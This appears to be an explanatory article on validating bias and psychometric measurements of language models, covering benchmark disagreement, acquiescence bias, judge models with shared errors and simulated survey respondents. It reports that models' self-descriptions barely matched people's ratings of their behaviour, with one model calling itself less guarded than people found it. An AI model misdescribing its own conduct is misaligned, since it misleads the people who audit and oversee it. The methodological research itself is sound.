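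Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and keeping the 48 that ranked the models reliably. Benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often correlated weakly or even negatively with others of the same kind. The results for race and gender bias resembled the invented matrix, in that the model rankings for race and gender within one benchmark were more alike than the rankings for gender in two different benchmarks.

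Accuracy on BBQ, the question set that includes the example about late arrivals at a board meeting, also seems to measure something other than bias. Its correlations with reasoning benchmarks averaged 0.15 higher than those with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model can fail to answer "not enough information" because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and both errors lower accuracy equally. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

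Desai and colleagues acknowledge that bias may have several unrelated parts, so the weak correlations don't prove that the bias benchmarks are badly made. The study also did not control for general ability, which could raise correlations between unrelated tests. But a company that cites one benchmark as evidence of low bias in general is assuming that the benchmarks agree, which the study did not find.

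### Reverse-worded items

An auditor can use a single questionnaire to separate the trait it measures from the common habit of agreeing with whatever one reads. Psychologists do this by mixing forward-worded items, such as "I worry about things", with reverse-worded ones, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a habitual yes-sayer agrees with both.

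Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the response habit, and k is 1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with a trait of 4 and no habit answers 4 to forward items and 2 to reverse items. A model with a neutral trait of 3 and a habit of +1 answers 4 to both. With forward items alone, the two models look identical. With both kinds, half the difference between the two averages gives the trait's distance from the midpoint (1 and 0), and the mean of the two averages minus the midpoint gives the habit (0 and 1).

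Across many respondents, the covariance between the forward and reverse averages equals the variance of the response habit minus the variance of the trait, so a positive covariance means the habit varies more. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. Depending on the trait, the correlation between forward and reverse averages was −0.69 to −0.82 in people and +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The response habit accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% between models.

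These percentages describe differences between models and do not mean that habit determines most of each answer. Models scored close to the midpoint on the traits themselves, so they differed mostly in habit. The habit was weaker in commercial models than in open ones, but among open models it was only slightly weaker in larger ones. Five small or medium-sized models gave the same number for every item.

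A score that counts agreement with stereotypes has the same weakness as Meyer and colleagues' tests of personality and attitudes to risk. An auditor could pair "Men are better suited than women to science" with the opposite claim. A model that agrees with 30% of the stereotypes and 28% of their opposites hardly leans either way, while one that agrees with 30% and 2% clearly leans towards the stereotypes. If a persona raises both figures by 10 points, it has made the model more likely to agree without changing its lean. A model that rejects both statements could be fair or could tend to reject any statement. Adding "Women and men are equally suited to science" helps distinguish the two, because a fair model should agree with it.

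### Self-description and behaviour

Even a well-balanced questionnaire may not predict what a model does. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) measured five traits with 300 items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests. Three judge models rated these answers on the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of the answers.

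The models' self-descriptions were very consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18), compared with 0.51 between the human ratings and the judge models' ratings. The clearest exception was wordiness, at 0.40, although with 25 models even that could be due to chance. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

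Noise in the human ratings cannot explain the gap. An unreliable measure limits how strongly any other measure can correlate with it, and Contreras calculates that limit as 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. The traits did not include bias between groups, but an auditor who asks a model how fairly it treats people relies on the kind of self-description that failed here.

### Judge models that share errors

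The same experiment shows the risk of checking one model only with another. For responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with judge models' ratings but 0.18 with people's. A researcher who used only judge models would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

One explanation is that judges' scores and self-descriptions both reflect an idea of a good assistant that people don't fully share. If a single quality explained all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-descriptions and people's scores should be at least about 0.31, the product of the correlations between judges and self-descriptions (0.53) and between judges and people (0.59). The observed correlation is 0.18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be chance. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

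Desai and colleagues found related evidence in benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They could better predict how similar two benchmarks' rankings were from whether both used a judge model than from whether both were meant to measure the same thing.

Judges that share errors can measure a bias that isn't there. Suppose half of a model's texts about each of two groups contain a stereotype. Three judges all miss the same 30% of the stereotypes about one group, perhaps because those texts are in dialect, and the same 10% of those about the other. They find stereotypes in 35% and 45% of the texts, a false gap of 10 points. They also agree perfectly, so neither a majority vote nor a check of their agreement reveals the problem. If dialect is the cause, a persona that makes the model write in dialect would also seem to reduce its stereotyping. To detect such errors, people have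 to label a sample of texts from each group and configuration, because a judge's overall accuracy can hide differences between groups or configurations.

### Simulated answers against real ones

Researchers can check simulated respondents directly against human answers, but the result depends on what they compare. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, started with 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measured belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve. The other asked for gut feelings towards African-Americans and towards European-Americans, and was scored as the difference between those two answers.

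Cummins simulated all 85 people in 252 configurations. Each configuration combined one of nine models, run at one of several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, with one of three amounts of personal information and one of three ways of presenting the questions (all together, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time). Cummins judged the simulated answers on whether they ranked the people correctly, had a realistic spread of scores, and showed the right correlation between the two questionnaires.

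| Criterion | Human benchmark | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, just world | 1 if perfect | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Ranking, gut feelings | 1 if perfect | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance from human scores, just world | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Distance from human scores, gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Correlation between questionnaires | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

The distance between two distributions is the average amount, as a share of the scale, that scores would have to move to turn one into the other. The benchmark is the typical distance between two random halves of the human sample. The range of distances covers the middle 95% of configurations.

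Success on one criterion mostly did not predict success on another. Configurations that reproduced the spread of scores well on one questionnaire did not reliably do so on the other. On the just-world questionnaire, configurations that ranked people better tended to have a more realistic spread but to reproduce the correlation between the questionnaires less accurately. These relationships were weak, with none stronger than 0.39.

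Small changes in setup also affected the correlation between the questionnaires. With GPT-3.5, full personal information and one question at a time, it was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. Some of this variation is noise, since a correlation from 85 people is uncertain by about ±0.2. But noise alone would give the configurations' correlations a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the standard deviation among the 31 usable configurations at temperature 0 was 0.37.

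The human benchmark was noisy too. When Cummins split the 85 people at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, compared with 0.26 between a simulated sample and a human half. By that standard, the simulations did almost as well as a second small group of people. However, the configuration that most often did better than the second human half received no personal information, so it reproduced the correlation without simulating specific people.

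### Repeating a published simulation

In a second study, Cummins repeated an influential experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2023) that used a 2016 American election survey. The model receives a person's answers to most of the questions and predicts the missing one. The researcher then measures how strongly each pair of answers is associated in the real and simulated data, and correlates the two lists of associations. A high correlation means that the simulation reproduces which opinions and characteristics go together. The correlation was 0.72 in the data from the original experiment.

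Cummins ran 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt style and the amount of information. Thirteen produced too few usable answers, partly because models refused to predict someone's age, gender or race. In the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Without the questions about age, gender and race, all 66 were usable, and the range widened to 0.01 to 0.86.

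The top correlation, 0.84, is less impressive than it looks because it must have come from a configuration with fewer than 100 complete respondents. Among configurations with at least 100, the highest was 0.78. The top configuration's associations also differed from the human ones by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.05 in the original experiment. It was therefore better than the original experiment at ordering the associations but worse at estimating their size.

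That configuration used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full information. In the first study, the same model and settings did worse than about three quarters of configurations at reproducing the correlation between the two questionnaires. Researchers therefore can't assume that a configuration that worked in someone else's study will work in their own.

Cummins recommends choosing the criterion in advance, selecting a configuration using one part of the human data, and then testing it on the rest. In the election survey, the selected configuration scored 0.88 on the first half of the data and 0.80 on the second. In the smaller study, the simulation matched the human figure of 0.17 almost exactly in the first half, but gave −0.02 in the second, where the human figure was 0.36. Halves of about 42 people are too small for this purpose. The method also requires real answers from the population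 being simulated, which reduces the savings from simulation.

### Labels that change a conclusion

Many researchers use language models to label texts written by people, and bias auditors use them to label other models' outputs. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied how often such labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

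The error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. It was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, while picking conclusions at random would give about 63%. Models missed real differences more often than they reported false ones. Errors were most common when the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, where a second set of human labels might also have changed the conclusion.

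A dishonest researcher could produce false findings much more often by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. This is not very surprising, because each task had at least 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. It is more worrying that in 68.3% of cases with a real difference, some combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

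The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in errors that Baumann and colleagues could account for, but it could still change individual conclusions.

Human labels were the best protection against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers added model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended level, but they raised the false negative rate (the share of real differences that went undetected) by up to 60 percentage points. Which method suits an auditor depends on whether it is worse to wrongly report that a persona increases stereotyping or to miss that it does.

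### When measures disagree

Before interpreting a disagreement, an auditor should check whether noise can explain it. The highest correlation that two measures can be expected to show is

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, the highest correlation to expect between them is 0.48 (the square root of the product of the reliabilities), even if both measure exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.40 would then be good agreement, but between two tests with reliabilities of 0.90 it would suggest that they measure partly different things.

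If noise does not explain why two measures disagree, the items on which they conflict may show what each one captures. For example, tests with names and tests with dialect capture reactions to different cues. It is better for the auditor to report both results than to average them, and to base the decision on the measure closest to the actual use, provided the auditor chose that measure before seeing the results.

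Two bias measures can also agree only under certain conditions. *From Prompts to Constructs*, a 2025 framework for psychological research on language models, lists it as a threat to validity when correlations between measures change with the model, prompt, answer format or temperature. An auditor who finds that two bias measures agree should therefore test them again under at least one other prompt before dropping the one that takes more work.

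### When people are a poor standard

Human data can be biased in the same way as the model. Van der Wal and colleagues describe a word-association score that researchers validated against a psychological test of people's unconscious associations, but that test's validity is disputed. People also give answers they consider socially acceptable, so a model that matches their survey answers may not match their behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest giving people and models the same task, and combining direct questions with indirect tests.

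Whether a model should share people's biases depends on its purpose. A simulation of racial attitudes should reproduce people's prejudices, but a hiring model should not reproduce those of recruiters. Comparing a hiring model with recruiters can still show whether using it would increase or reduce discrimination, but its fairness has to be judged by a separate standard, such as equal treatment of matched applicants.

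Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which gave them a cleaner standard for their experiment. Those texts may matter most in a bias audit, for example because members of the group concerned recognise an insult that others miss. An auditor can keep them and report the results separately for each group of labellers.

### Matching the check to the use

A measure can meet one criterion and fail another, so the check has to fit the measure's intended use. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of validity for simulated respondents.

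| Validity | What has to match | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Each person's answer | Filling in missing answers |
| Distributional | The average, spread and shape of all answers | Showing how opinions vary |
| Substantive | Differences between groups and other relationships | Comparing groups, explaining opinions |

They applied this framework to a European survey about artificial intelligence, using profiles of more than 10,000 respondents. Of the four language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individual people's answers on general attitudes. But its answers had only 54% of the human spread, while GPT-4.1 mini's had 85% and a more realistic distribution overall. Conventional statistical programs trained on real answers predicted individuals better than any of the language models, but their predictions had about half the human spread. The best choice among these therefore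 depends on the purpose.

The kind of question also mattered. On specific uses of AI at work, such as monitoring staff, all four language models gave less favourable answers than people did, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a four-point scale. On the broader questions, some of the models still ranked age and education groups in much the same order as people did, so an analysis of which groups are more positive could be roughly right even when the models misjudge how positive each group is.

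Substantive validity is usually the relevant kind of validity for a study of bias. If a researcher wants to know whether a new persona changes the gap between women's and men's answers, the simulated gap has to match the human gap under both the old persona and the new one.
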